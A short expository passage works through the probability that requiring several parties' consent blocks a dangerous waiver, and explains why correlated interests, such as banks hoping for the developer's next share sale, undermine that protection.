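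Requiring several parties to consent to a waiver avoids the volunteer's dilemma, because any party can block the waiver by refusing to sign. Suppose each of five parties has a 30% chance of refusing a waiver that would endanger the public. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. But they would also block some harmless waivers. If each has a 5% chance of refusing a harmless waiver, the chance that at least one refuses is about 23%.

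These figures depend on the parties deciding independently, and five banks that all hope to work on the developer's next share sale would not do so. Requiring consent from one bank and one hospital association would probably protect the public better than requiring it from all five banks.
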